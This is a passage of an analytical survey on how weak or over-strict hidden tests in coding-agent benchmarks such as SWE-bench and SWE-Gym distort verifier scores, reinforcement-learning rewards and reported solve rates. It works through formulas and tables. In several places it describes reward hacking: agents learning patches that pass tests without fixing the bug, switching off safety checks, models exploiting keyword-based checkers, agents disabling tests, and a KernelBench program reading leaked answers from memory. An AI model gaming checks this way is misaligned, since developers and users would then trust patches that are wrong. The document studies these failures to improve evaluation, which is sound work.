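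By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. Another 37.3% were undetermined because the two models did not both call them correct. The rule catches patches that break something, but it misses incomplete fixes. On the other hand, when two of the paper's authors reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12. At those rates, 17–21% of the passing patches would be wrong.

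The figure doesn't apply directly to the 1,318 successes in SWE-Gym's verifier, because other models wrote those patches. Zhang and colleagues had already removed or repaired the tasks whose tests they found too strict. But it would be surprising if nearly all of the 1,318 were correct.

Tests that reject reasonable fixes were also common, with at least one in 55% of 2,001 tasks. In a sample of 512 original tasks, such tests affected 74% of the tasks that the model never solved in eight attempts, but only 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping unsolved tasks, as Shum and colleagues did, therefore probably removes many of the worst cases. It does little to reduce false passes, which made up 19% to 36% of passing patches at every difficulty level.

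### What the scores mean

Training pushes a verifier's score towards the share of similar attempts that passed. How this relates to correctness can be derived from three quantities. Let *q* be the chance that a patch is correct, given everything the verifier can see. Let *a* be the chance that the tests accept an incorrect patch, and *b* the chance that they reject a correct one. (Both are rates here, not numbers of patches.) A patch can pass either because it is correct and the tests accept it, or because it is incorrect and the tests accept it anyway:

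```
chance of passing = q(1 - b) + (1 - q)a
                  = a + (1 - a - b)q
```

Suppose the tests accept 15% of incorrect patches and reject 5% of correct ones. The ideal score is then 0.15 + 0.8*q*:

| Chance that the patch is correct | Score the verifier learns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 95% |

The scores are miscalibrated. A patch with no chance of being correct gets 15%, and one that is certain to be correct gets only 95%. But the ranking is right, so the patch with the highest score is still the one most likely to be correct. The ranking holds whenever *a* and *b* are constant and add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1, passing gives no information about correctness, and above 1 the ranking reverses.

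*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version of this result, which also covers training sets where the proportion of successes differs from that in real use. Balancing successes and failures, as Pan and colleagues did, therefore changes the scores but not their order. Someone who knew *a* and *b* could also convert the scores back into chances of being correct, in the example by subtracting 0.15 and dividing by 0.8.

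### When the errors follow a pattern

The assumption that *a* is constant is the weak point. It holds only if nothing in a patch helps predict whether the tests will miss its fault, but real tests miss some faults far more often than others. In django-10973, for example, 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert the password to text.

Consider two patches for a bug like sympy-22714, where a safety check fires when it shouldn't. One patch repairs the check and has a 70% chance of being correct. With the same error rates as before, its score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 71%. The other patch switches the check off and has a 10% chance of being correct. Suppose the tests rarely include the inputs the check was meant to block, so they accept 90% of incorrect patches of this kind. The second patch's score is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 91%. A verifier that has learned its task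 perfectly therefore scores the patch that switches the check off higher than the one that repairs it.

Over-strict tests can distort the order in a similar way. If they reject correct patches because an error message is worded differently from the developers' version, the verifier learns to favour patches with the developers' wording.

Differences in error rates between tasks matter less. A verifier chooses an answer by comparing attempts at the same task, so their ranking stays the same as long as *a* and *b* are constant within that task.

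This also limits what more training data can do. Shum and colleagues hope that a large training set will average out the errors, which is reasonable if the errors are random. If they follow a pattern, more data helps the verifier estimate more accurately how often each kind of wrong patch passes, so it more consistently favors the kinds that the tests miss.

The strength of this effect in practice is an open question. A verifier is built from a language model already trained on a great deal of code, so it may give a low score to a patch that disables a safety check even if its labels mark such patches as correct. It also has to judge patches for projects it wasn't trained on, so it can't rely on the quirks of one project's tests. But developers in many projects write a test for the reported case and little else, so a verifier that prefers patches that fix only that case would score well in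 almost every project.

### Why a good verifier can look worse than it is

Researchers usually also evaluate a verifier against test results. When it correctly rejects a false pass, the evaluation counts this as a mistake.

A common measure of a verifier is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen passing patch above a randomly chosen failing one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose that 20% of the passing patches are wrong and 5% of the failing ones are right, and that a verifier ranks every correct patch above every incorrect one but orders two patches at random if both are correct or both are incorrect.

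| Passing patch | Failing patch | Share of pairs | Credit the verifier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 76% | 1 |
| Correct | Correct | 4% | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 19% | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 1% | 0 |

Its AUC comes to 0.76 + 0.02 + 0.095, or 0.875, although its judgement of correctness is perfect. The general formula from Menon and colleagues gives the same result. If *w* is the share of passing patches that are wrong and *r* is the share of failing patches that are right, then:

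```
measured AUC = (1 - w - r) × true AUC + (w + r)/2
```

Shum and colleagues report a best AUC of 0.783 for SWE-RM, and 0.768 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max. With the error rates above, the formula would correct 0.768 to a true AUC of about 0.86. But the formula assumes that the wrong patches that pass the tests are a random sample of all wrong patches. If SWE-RM has learned which faults the tests miss, its true AUC could be lower than the measured one. The published figures are not enough to determine whether the true AUC is higher or lower.

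The same problem affects calibration. In their theoretical analysis, Shum and colleagues define a well-calibrated score as one that matches the chance that an attempt is correct, but their experiments compare scores with test results. A score of 0.9 can therefore exactly match the chance of passing, but if a fifth of passing patches are wrong, the chance that the patch is correct may be closer to 72%.

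Hu and Chong report that their verifier agreed with the tests on 78% of 43,445 attempts. About 66% of those attempts had passed, so a verifier that always answered YES would agree with the tests 66% of the time. If 20% of the passes were wrong and 5% of the failures were right, a verifier that judged every patch correctly would agree with the tests only 85% of the time. Hu and Chong's verifier rejected 4,242 attempts that had passed. It was probably right to reject some of these, but Hu and Chong don't examine them.

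This kind of scoring most disadvantages methods that look for faults beyond the tests. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent studies the project and writes a list of criteria, which a model then uses to judge patches without running any tests. The paper reports that this reveals faults that the available tests may not catch. But its main comparison uses solve rates on SWE-bench Verified, where rejecting a passing patch because of such a fault can only lower the result. The benchmark for generated tests by Lu and colleagues has the same weakness.

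### Choosing the best of ten attempts

Label errors matter most when a verifier picks one patch out of many. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 30% chance of being correct and passing the tests, a 10% chance of passing the tests despite being wrong, and a 60% chance of failing them. With one attempt, the measured solve rate is 40% and the true solve rate is 30%.

Suppose an agent makes ten independent attempts at each task, and a verifier that predicts the tests perfectly chooses among them. Each attempt has a 60% chance of failing, so all ten fail on 0.6% of tasks (0.6 to the power of ten). The verifier finds a passing patch on the rest, so the solve rate is 99.4%. If it picks at random among the passing patches, a quarter of its choices are wrong, and it chooses a correct patch on only 74.5% of tasks.

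| How the patch is chosen | Measured solve rate | Tasks with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Perfect test predictor, picks at random among passing patches | 99.4% | 74.5% |
| Perfect test predictor, prefers false passes | 99.4% | 34.3% |
| Perfect test predictor, prefers correct patches | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Perfect judge of correctness, ignores the tests | 97.6% | 97.2% |

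These figures are calculated, not measured. The three test predictors have the same solve rate on the tests, but the share of tasks they really solve ranges from 34% to 97%. They differ in how they rank passing patches, which the tests don't measure. A verifier that strongly prefers patches that exploit a blind spot would be close to the worst of the three.

The perfect judge of correctness has a lower solve rate than all three. When none of the ten attempts is correct, it does not favor false passes over patches that fail the tests, so it sometimes misses a point that a test predictor would get. A researcher who compared these verifiers by solve rate would discard the judge of correctness and might keep the predictor that favors false passes.

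The example also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 58% of attempts correct and 2% false passes, and half are hard, with 2% correct and 18% false passes. The single-attempt averages are the same as before. With ten attempts and a test predictor that picks at random among passing patches, the solve rate is 94.6%, but the selected patch is correct on only 52.8% of tasks. The share of wrong patches among selected patches that pass rises from 25% with one attempt to 44% with ten, because most of the additional passes come from hard tasks, where a passing patch is usually wrong.

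Real verifiers are far from perfect at predicting test results. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no special training as a verifier, chose among three attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The chosen patches passed the tests on 78.2% of tasks, compared with 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 84.4% if the verifier had picked a passing patch whenever there was one. The gain over Claude Opus 4.5 is seven tasks out of 500. If even a tenth of the passing patches are wrong, about 39 are false passes, so the number of correct patches could have risen by more than seven, stayed the same or fallen.

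### An earlier experiment with stronger tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured what happens when they use an imperfect check to choose among many attempts and a stricter one to judge the result. They used short Python problems from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. A model wrote solutions to each problem until one passed the original tests. The researchers then checked that solution with the larger test sets from HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

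Weaker models produced false passes at a higher rate than stronger ones, which limits what they can gain from repeated attempts. If 75% of a weak model's passing solutions are correct, retrying until one passes can't raise its accuracy above 75%, however many times it tries. A stronger model that is correct 80% of the time on its first attempt will do better. Stroebl and colleagues found that several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

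They also calculated the best number of attempts to make when a wrong solution does harm. A correct solution earned 1 point, a false pass lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up scored 0. Even with no penalty for making more attempts, the best number was often five or fewer, because the problems still unsolved after several attempts are harder and produce more false passes. For some weak models and high penalties, the best number was zero. In the example with ten attempts, where a quarter of the passing patches are wrong, submitting a patch stops being worthwhile once the penalty for a false pass is more than three times the reward for a correct patch.

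The limit doesn't apply directly to learned verifiers. In this experiment, the tests accepted or rejected each solution separately, whereas a learned verifier ranks several patches and can, in principle, put the correct ones first. The experiment also used single-function problems and models that are now old.

Stroebl and colleagues' method is still useful. They point out that they would have missed the false passes if they had used the original tests both to choose the solutions and to score them. Work on learned verifiers for coding agents usually has this flaw, because the training labels and the final score come from the same kind of tests.

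### Verifiers trained on cleaned labels

So far, researchers have measured how often SWE-Gym's labels are wrong and how much verifiers raise solve rates, as measured by tests. Verifiers' learned preference for incorrect patches that pass the tests and the size of the error in the AUC are mathematical predictions. Researchers have not confirmed either one on a real verifier for coding agents.

A direct test would be to train two verifiers on the same attempts, one with the original labels and one with corrected labels, and compare how often each chooses a correct patch, as judged by people who haven't seen the test results. No such experiment seems to have been published. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they used their audited tasks to train agents, not verifiers. They have released their verdicts and the evidence for each, so part of the material for the experiment already exists.

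## What does an agent learn when weak tests decide its reward?

A verifier chooses among patches that an agent has already written, whereas training changes which patches the agent writes. During training, an incorrect patch that passes the tests can become a demonstration that the agent learns to imitate, or it can earn a reward in reinforcement learning.

### False passes as demonstrations

Developers collect demonstrations by having an agent attempt many tasks and keeping the attempts that pass the hidden tests. They then train a model to reproduce those attempts, giving each equal weight. If a quarter of the passing patches are wrong, so are a quarter of the demonstrations, and the model also learns the habits that produced the errors, such as stopping work as soon as the reported example runs.

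This kind of training can still help, though false passes limit the improvement. At the previous section's rates, 30% of attempts pass and are correct, while 10% pass but are wrong. A model that perfectly imitated the passing attempts would pass every time and be correct 75% of the time, up from 30%.

A larger share of the demonstrations is wrong if developers keep only one passing attempt per task to make them more varied. In the previous section's example with easy and hard tasks, choosing a random passing patch from ten attempts raised the share of wrong patches from 25% to 44%, and it would do the same to demonstrations.

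### False passes as rewards

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its failures as well as its successes. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training compares each attempt with the others:

```
advantage = (reward - mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, two are false passes and four fail. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. With weak tests, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Sound tests would reject the false passes, lowering the mean to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43.

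| Attempts | Advantage with weak tests | Advantage with sound tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct patches | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| 2 false passes | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| 4 failing patches | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Weak tests therefore reinforce wrong patches and also reinforce correct ones less strongly, because the correct ones no longer stand out as much from the group.

A false pass has the most influence when it is the only pass. In a group of eight attempts, its advantage is +2.65, the highest possible, and the seven failures each get −0.38. If all eight patches are wrong, sound tests would reject them all. Every reward would then equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the task. If one of the seven failures is a correct patch that an over-strict test rejected, training discourages the correct patch and strongly encourages the wrong one.

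On hard tasks, a group of attempts often contains false passes but no correct patch. In the example with easy and hard tasks, 2% of attempts at a hard task are correct and 18% are false passes, so 68% of groups of eight contain at least one false pass and no correct patch. On the easy tasks, where 58% of attempts are correct and 2% are false passes, only 0.03% of groups do.

Agents can deliberately game tests, for example by disabling them, but an agent can also learn to write incorrect patches that pass weak tests without noticing that the tests are weak.

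### When random errors only slow learning down

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens if the errors are random, which means that *a* and *b*, again the chances that the tests accept a wrong solution and reject a correct one, are constant within a task. What matters is

```
J = 1 - a - b
```

This is the same factor by which wrong labels compress a learned verifier's scores. If *p* is the share of the agent's attempts that are wrong, the basic version of the model gives its rate of change during training as

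```
dp/dt = -η × (J/σ) × p²(1 - p)²
```

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. When *J* is positive, the share of wrong attempts shrinks towards zero. When *J* is zero, the rewards carry no information and the share stays where it is. When *J* is negative, it grows until the agent is always wrong.

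Tests that accept 15% of wrong patches and reject 5% of correct ones give a *J* of 0.8. An agent trained with these tests should end up as good as one trained with perfect tests, but take longer to get there. Rad and colleagues say that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed.

Tests that reject correct solutions slow the last part of training more than tests that only accept wrong ones. Ten times as much training eventually cuts the agent's remaining errors by a factor of about 100 if the tests never reject a correct solution, but by a factor of only about ten if they sometimes do. Once an agent is nearly always right, a rare failure would normally stand out and get a large negative advantage, but random rejections of correct solutions hide it.

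*J* is negative when the tests accept a larger share of wrong patches than of correct ones. That would be strange for a whole benchmark, but it can happen on a single task. In django-16667, for example, the hidden test requires the text `0-0-0`, which the issue never mentions. If a test like this accepted 20% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, *J* would be −0.1.

Training also favours false passes on hard tasks because it can only reinforce what the agent already does sometimes. If the agent never writes a correct patch for a task but occasionally writes a wrong one that passes the tests, training can make only the wrong patch more common.

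### Why a positive *J* is not enough

Tests miss some faults more often than others, so *J* can be positive while the agent gets worse. With a bug like sympy-22714, an agent can either repair a faulty safety check or switch it off. In the previous section's example, a patch that repairs the check is correct 70% of the time and passes the tests 71% of the time. A patch that switches it off is correct 10% of the time but passes about 91%.

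Suppose the agent starts by switching the check off in half its attempts and repairing it in the other half. In a large group, the average advantage is about +0.25 for switching it off and −0.25 for repairing it. With sound tests, the averages would be −0.61 and +0.61, respectively. If training continues until the agent always switches the check off, its solve rate rises from 81% to 91%, while the share of correct patches falls from 40% to 10%.

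Across attempts at the start, these tests accept 95% of correct patches and 71% of wrong ones, so *J* is +0.24. The theory for random errors would therefore predict steady improvement. That prediction fails here because the agent can control which approach it takes more easily than whether its patch is correct. A shortcut that reliably passes the tests earns more reward than a genuine attempt at a repair that sometimes goes wrong.

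In the model of Rad and colleagues, the solution that was most common at the start of training gradually crowds out others with the same reward, even if they always pass. They derive this for correct solutions, but the equations depend only on rewards, so it should apply equally to a wrong patch that the tests always accept. Training would then remove either the correct repair or the false pass, whichever was less common at the start. In a variant that penalises each update for moving far from the current model, the ratio between the two stays the same.

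These calculations cover one task at a time. A real agent carries habits from one task to another, so sound tests on some tasks could counteract weak tests on others, or the reverse.

### Experiments in mathematics

With arithmetic, researchers can know the true answer and control the checking errors exactly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They altered the answer-checking program so that it made a particular kind of mistake, and tracked both the reward and the true accuracy.

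| Mistake in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rises later, but to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Rises later, but to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

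Rejecting a format did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid it and then received useful rewards again. When near misses counted as correct, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all attempts in a group then received the same reward, so the models had hardly anything left to learn from.

The two keywords show how much the kind of false pass matters. A model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly. But the models trained with "python" began writing what looked like Python code, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, one gave −33.054, while the answer is 79.637. The reward encouraged a way of working that conflicts with doing the sum, and the models lost their earlier ability to do it.

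The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Hardly any early answers contained "python", so the checker began with very few false passes, yet it caused the worst outcome. In another comparison, accepting wrong answers on only one side of the right one could cause a collapse. Accepting them on both sides produced a strictly higher error rate but only stopped the improvement early.

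In code, an incomplete fix is probably most like a near miss, since an agent that writes one is partway to a correct patch. Switching off a safety check is closer to the "python" case because the agent does it instead of making the correct repair. These comparisons are analogies, and experiments on sums cannot establish how often either happens in software.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with both existing checkers and artificial errors. A rule-based checker compares the final answer with the expected one and tends to reject correct answers in an unusual format. A language model acting as judge is more likely to accept wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of problems.

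| Model | Untrained | Trained with rules | Trained with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |

All four models did worse when trained with the judge than with the other checker, and Llama ended up less accurate than before training. This fits the finding that false passes do more harm than false rejections, although the two checkers also differ in other ways. Egashira and colleagues cite a similar study by Huang and colleagues, in which model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers. Training with the model-based checkers still gave worse results, because the trained models learned to exploit them.

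Not every result fits the theory that random errors are harmless in the long run. One study that Egashira and colleagues cite found little loss with up to 40% of rewards flipped at random. But Cai and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the answer's format. *J* was positive for every format, yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score still fell from 20.3% to 17.6%.

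### Can a formula correct the rewards?

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for training with a faulty checker that wrongly accepts answers at rate *a* and wrongly rejects them at rate *b*. One estimates the true reward from the observed reward *r* as (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). The other needs only *b*, and gives a passing answer a weight of *b* and a failing one a weight of *b* − 1. In the experiment with format-dependent errors, the corrections raised accuracy to 31.2% and 31.9%.

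These gains are weaker evidence about errors than they seem. By default, the first correction compares each estimated reward with the average for the other attempts. The *a* is the same in both, so it cancels out, leaving the ordinary difference in rewards multiplied by a constant. Egashira and colleagues therefore say that the correction effectively changes the learning rate.

Cai and colleagues point out that ordinary GRPO would cancel the constant too, so they don't divide by the group's standard deviation. The corrected and uncorrected runs therefore scale rewards differently, which may account for much of the improvement.

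More importantly for coding agents, both formulas give every passing attempt at a task the same corrected value, because a correct patch and a false pass both receive a reward of 1. Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains when the checker's errors are related to what the model writes. In the sympy example, the agent would still learn to switch the check off. Distinguishing a correct patch from a false pass requires new evidence about the individual patch, such as another test.

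### Experiments with code

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction on short Python programming tasks with the model Qwen-2.5-3B, corrupting the rewards at random and varying the error rates. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. This supports the theory in code as well as in mathematics, but only for the random errors that the theory assumes, whereas the gaps in real test suites follow patterns.

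A study of patches for real projects comes closer to those gaps, although it involves no training. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, had a model revise its patches until they passed a test that the model could see. They used TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The experiment had these steps:

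1. An existing system, Agentless, wrote a patch for each issue, and another, e-Otter++, used the same model to write a test from the issue and the old code.
2. If the test failed on the old code and passed with the patch, the pair was finished.
3. Otherwise, the model looked at the test, the patch and the error messages, decided which of the two was at fault and changed it. It could repeat this up to 15 times.
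4. The benchmark's withheld tests then judged the patches that passed the visible test.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the visible test at first | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, fail the withheld tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Further patches that pass after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, fail the withheld tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All passing patches that fail the withheld tests | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

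In django-12308, Django's administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The visible test checked one value, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The revised patch converted values to JSON and showed the placeholder for an empty field whenever the conversion failed. It passed the visible test, but one of the withheld tests checks that Django still displays a value that can't be converted as it did before. With this patch, the administrator would see an empty field although the database contains data.

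For Claude, the revisions produced eight patches that passed both the visible and the withheld tests. One of the eight had already passed the withheld tests before revision, and two other patches stopped passing them, so the net gain was five tasks. The visible tests alone would have shown a gain of 22 tasks.

Hiding the test from the model didn't solve the problem. When Claude saw only a pass or fail result and some hints about the fault, 13 of its 18 newly passing patches failed the withheld tests. Without the hints, 8 of 14 failed. This matters for reinforcement learning, where the agent also can't see the hidden tests but is repeatedly told whether its patches pass them.

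The revised patches have a high failure rate partly because they come from the tasks on which the first patch and test disagreed, which are probably harder than the rest. Wu and colleagues add that revision changes both the number of patches that pass and the number that fail, and that the study doesn't show every kind of test-guided revision to be harmful. The withheld tests can also reject a correct patch. The model itself stayed the same throughout, so the study shows how revising a patch against a weak test can go wrong, but not what a model learns from thousands of such rewards.

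### Screening the tests before training

Shum and colleagues dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, which removes useless tasks but leaves misleading ones. GRPO already gives every attempt at an unsolved task an advantage of zero, so dropping these tasks saves computing time but hardly affects what the agent learns.

The same filter keeps tasks where every pass is false. In the hard-task example, requiring at least one pass in eight attempts would keep 83% of the tasks, and on 82% of those, every pass would be false.

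Developers could require a higher pass rate before training an agent on a task. This may slow learning only moderately, since the equations of Rad and colleagues imply that, with perfect tests, an agent learns fastest from tasks it solves half the time and about 29% as fast from a task it solves once in eight attempts. But the tasks it rarely solves are also the ones that would extend its abilities, and a high pass rate is no protection if the agent has a shortcut that reliably passes the tests.

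Strengthening the tests addresses the problem more directly. SWE-ABS cost $2.50 per task, and at that rate new tests for all 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym would cost about $6,100. Some of the new tests would reject correct patches, as some did in SWE-ABS. That is a serious fault for a published score, but it may be acceptable for training, because in the arithmetic experiments false rejections only delayed learning, while false passes stopped or reversed it. The exception is a task whose tests reject nearly every correct patch but still pass a wrong one.

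In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues suggest that models may learn merely to pass tests. Their stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed the original ones. But they retested finished patches and didn't train any agents, so their results can't show whether training caused the faults. A model could also write an incomplete fix because the task was too hard for it, or because it imitates human programmers, who often write incomplete fixes too.

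To separate these causes, researchers would have to train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with the original tests and one with stronger tests. They would then need to judge both agents' patches with checks that neither training run had used. Solve rates on an ordinary benchmark would not be enough, because an agent that had learned to exploit gaps common in developers' tests would find the same gaps there.

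## How should a reported solve rate be read?

Two quantities turn a reported solve rate into an estimate of the true one. If *R* is the reported rate, *f* the share of passing patches that are wrong and *g* the share of failing patches that are correct, then:

```
true rate = R(1 - f) + (1 - R)g
```

The first term is the share of tasks whose patch was correct and passed, and the second is the share whose patch was correct but failed.

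TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code reported 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which is 394 passes and 106 failures. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected 21% of those passes. If every rejection was right, the formula gives:

| *f* | *g* | Calculation | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0% | 0.788 × 0.79 | 62.3% |
| 21% | 4% | 0.788 × 0.79 + 0.212 × 0.04 | 63.1% |

A *g* of 4% is close to METR's result for failed patches (one issue in 27). With the upper bound from Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests, *g* would be 42% and the true rate 71.2%.

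At a high solve rate, an error in *f* matters more than an error in *g* because few patches fail. Here, one more point of *f* lowers the estimate by 0.79 points, while one more point of *g* raises it by 0.21. At low solve rates, an error in *g* matters more. With *f* at 21% and *g* at 4%, an agent with a reported solve rate below 16% actually solves more tasks than its score indicates.

### Why *f* and *g* don't transfer well

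Both quantities depend on the agent as well as on the tests. Suppose the tests accept 15% of incorrect patches and reject 5% of correct ones, whichever agent wrote the patch. Suppose also that a weak agent writes a correct patch for 30% of tasks and a strong agent does so for 80%.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 80% |
| Reported rate | 39% | 79% |
| Passing patches that are wrong (*f*) | 27% | 4% |
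| Failing patches that are correct (*g*) | 2.5% | 19% |

The strong agent has a lower *f* only because it writes fewer wrong patches that could pass the hidden tests. Someone who measured *f* and *g* on the weak agent and applied them to the strong one would estimate the strong agent's true solve rate at 58%, when it is 80%.

Real agents probably differ less than this. When Yu, Cao and colleagues retested 29 models with solve rates from 8.0% to 74.4%, the share of passes that failed the new tests ranged only from 21% to 34%. One possible reason is that stronger models make subtler mistakes, which the tests miss more often. Another is that the new tests wrongly rejected some patches, which affects good agents too.

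Even agents with similar scores can have a different *f*. *SWE-ABS* rejected between 15.5% (live-SWE-agent) and 21.1% (TRAE) of the passes from each of its top five agents. Correcting all five with one average *f* and *g* would lower their scores but keep their order, so it can't show whether a ranking is right.

### The estimates side by side

Every share in this table is a share of passing patches, as the formula requires. Published summaries often give the drop in the solve rate instead, which is smaller.

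| Study | Agents or models, and benchmark | Passing patches | A patch counts as wrong if | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | SWE-agent with GPT-4, original SWE-bench | 251 | developers reading it beside the reference patch find it incorrect, incomplete or in a different place | 31.1%, or 24.7% after relabelling |
| Wang and colleagues | CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, Verified | 877 | it fails the project's full test suite | 7.8% |
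| Wang and colleagues | Same | 877 | manual inspection finds it incorrect (extrapolated from 77 patches) or it fails the full suite | 11.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Same | 877 | a generated test separates it from the reference patch | 29.6% |
| UTBoost's tests, rerun by Yu, Cao and colleagues | Top 30 agents, Verified | 11,041 | it fails an added test | 1.0% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | Same | 11,041 | it fails an added test | 19.8%, or 15.2% without the tasks whose tests needed correcting by hand |
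| Ma and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, Verified | 425 | a language model finds a test that it fails and the reference patch passes | 31.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Same audit, 242 tasks from Pro | about 148 | same | about 72% |
| METR | Five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, three projects in Verified | about 265 | a maintainer would not merge it, for any reason | about 61%, or 42% after allowing for rejected human patches |
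| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-Gym | 1,854 | two language models call it incorrect and a script supports them | 26.1% |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts as wrong. The share of wrong patches among the same 877 is 7.8%, 11.0% or 29.6%, depending on the definition. The share also depends on how hard researchers look for errors. UTBoost's tests rejected 1.0% of one set of patches, and *SWE-ABS*'s tests rejected 19.8% of the same set. A low share of wrong patches can therefore mean that the patches are good or that the search was weak.

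An average of the table would mix these definitions and wouldn't estimate anything. The rows are also less independent than they look, because most use tasks from Verified. Wu and colleagues warn that studies with a shared benchmark are not statistically independent replications.

The better choice is the row whose definition fits the question. Someone who wants to know whether patches meet the issue's requirements needs human judgements of that. The 11.0% is the closest figure, though it counts every uncertain patch as correct. METR's figures suit someone who wants to merge patches without editing them. The choice has a large effect. When an agent's reported solve rate is 78.8% and *g* is zero, the true rate is 72.7% if *f* is 7.8% and 54.0% if *f* is 31.5%.

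### Which differences between agents survive?

A large lead is more likely to be real than a small one, and leads are smallest at the top of a leaderboard. TRAE was 1.4 points ahead of live-SWE-agent on the original tests but 3.2 points behind on the new ones.

The values of *f* for these two agents show roughly how large a lead has to be. If the leader loses 21.1% of its passes and its rival loses 15.5%, the leader stays ahead only if its reported rate is at least 1.07 times its rival's, or about 75% against a rival at 70%. With the wider range of 21% to 34% from the 29 models, even a model at 60% could lose its lead over one at 50% in the worst case. In practice, those models kept nearly the same order because their scores were much further apart than those of the top 30 agents.

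Small leads can also be due to chance, even if the tests are perfect. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 new tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither were the differences among three models that scored between 32% and 34%. The gap of about 35 points between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance.

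### Harder tasks need stronger tests

A low solve rate does not show that a benchmark's tests reject most incorrect patches, since the tasks may simply be hard. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered scores on the harder SWE-bench Pro by about as much as on Verified.

If two benchmarks have equally strong tests, *f* is higher on the harder one. The table of weak and strong agents can also be read as one agent on two benchmarks, an easy one where it writes a correct patch for 80% of tasks and a hard one where it does so for 30%. With the same tests, *f* is 4% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. To bring *f* down to 4% on the hard benchmark, its tests would have to accept only 1.6% of incorrect patches instead of 15%.

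The audit by Ma and colleagues fits this pattern, though the longer patches on Pro may explain part of the difference.

### Leaked solutions are a separate problem

The formula estimates how many submitted patches are correct. That count includes any the agent copied from a leaked solution, so it doesn't measure how many the agent worked out itself.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish outcome validity, which weak tests undermine, from task validity, which requires that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Leaked answers violate task validity, however good the tests are. In KernelBench, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, the correct answers were still in the processor's memory when the agent's program ran, so the program could read them instead of computing them. More tests would not have helped, because the answers it read were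 correct, and the remedy was to clear the memory.

Solutions to SWE-bench tasks can leak through the issue text, the project's later history, or the model's training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis found models copying fixes from the project history on SWE-bench Pro. Benchmark builders can delete fixes from the issue text and the history, but to prevent leaks through training data they need tasks that are newer than the model or have never been public.

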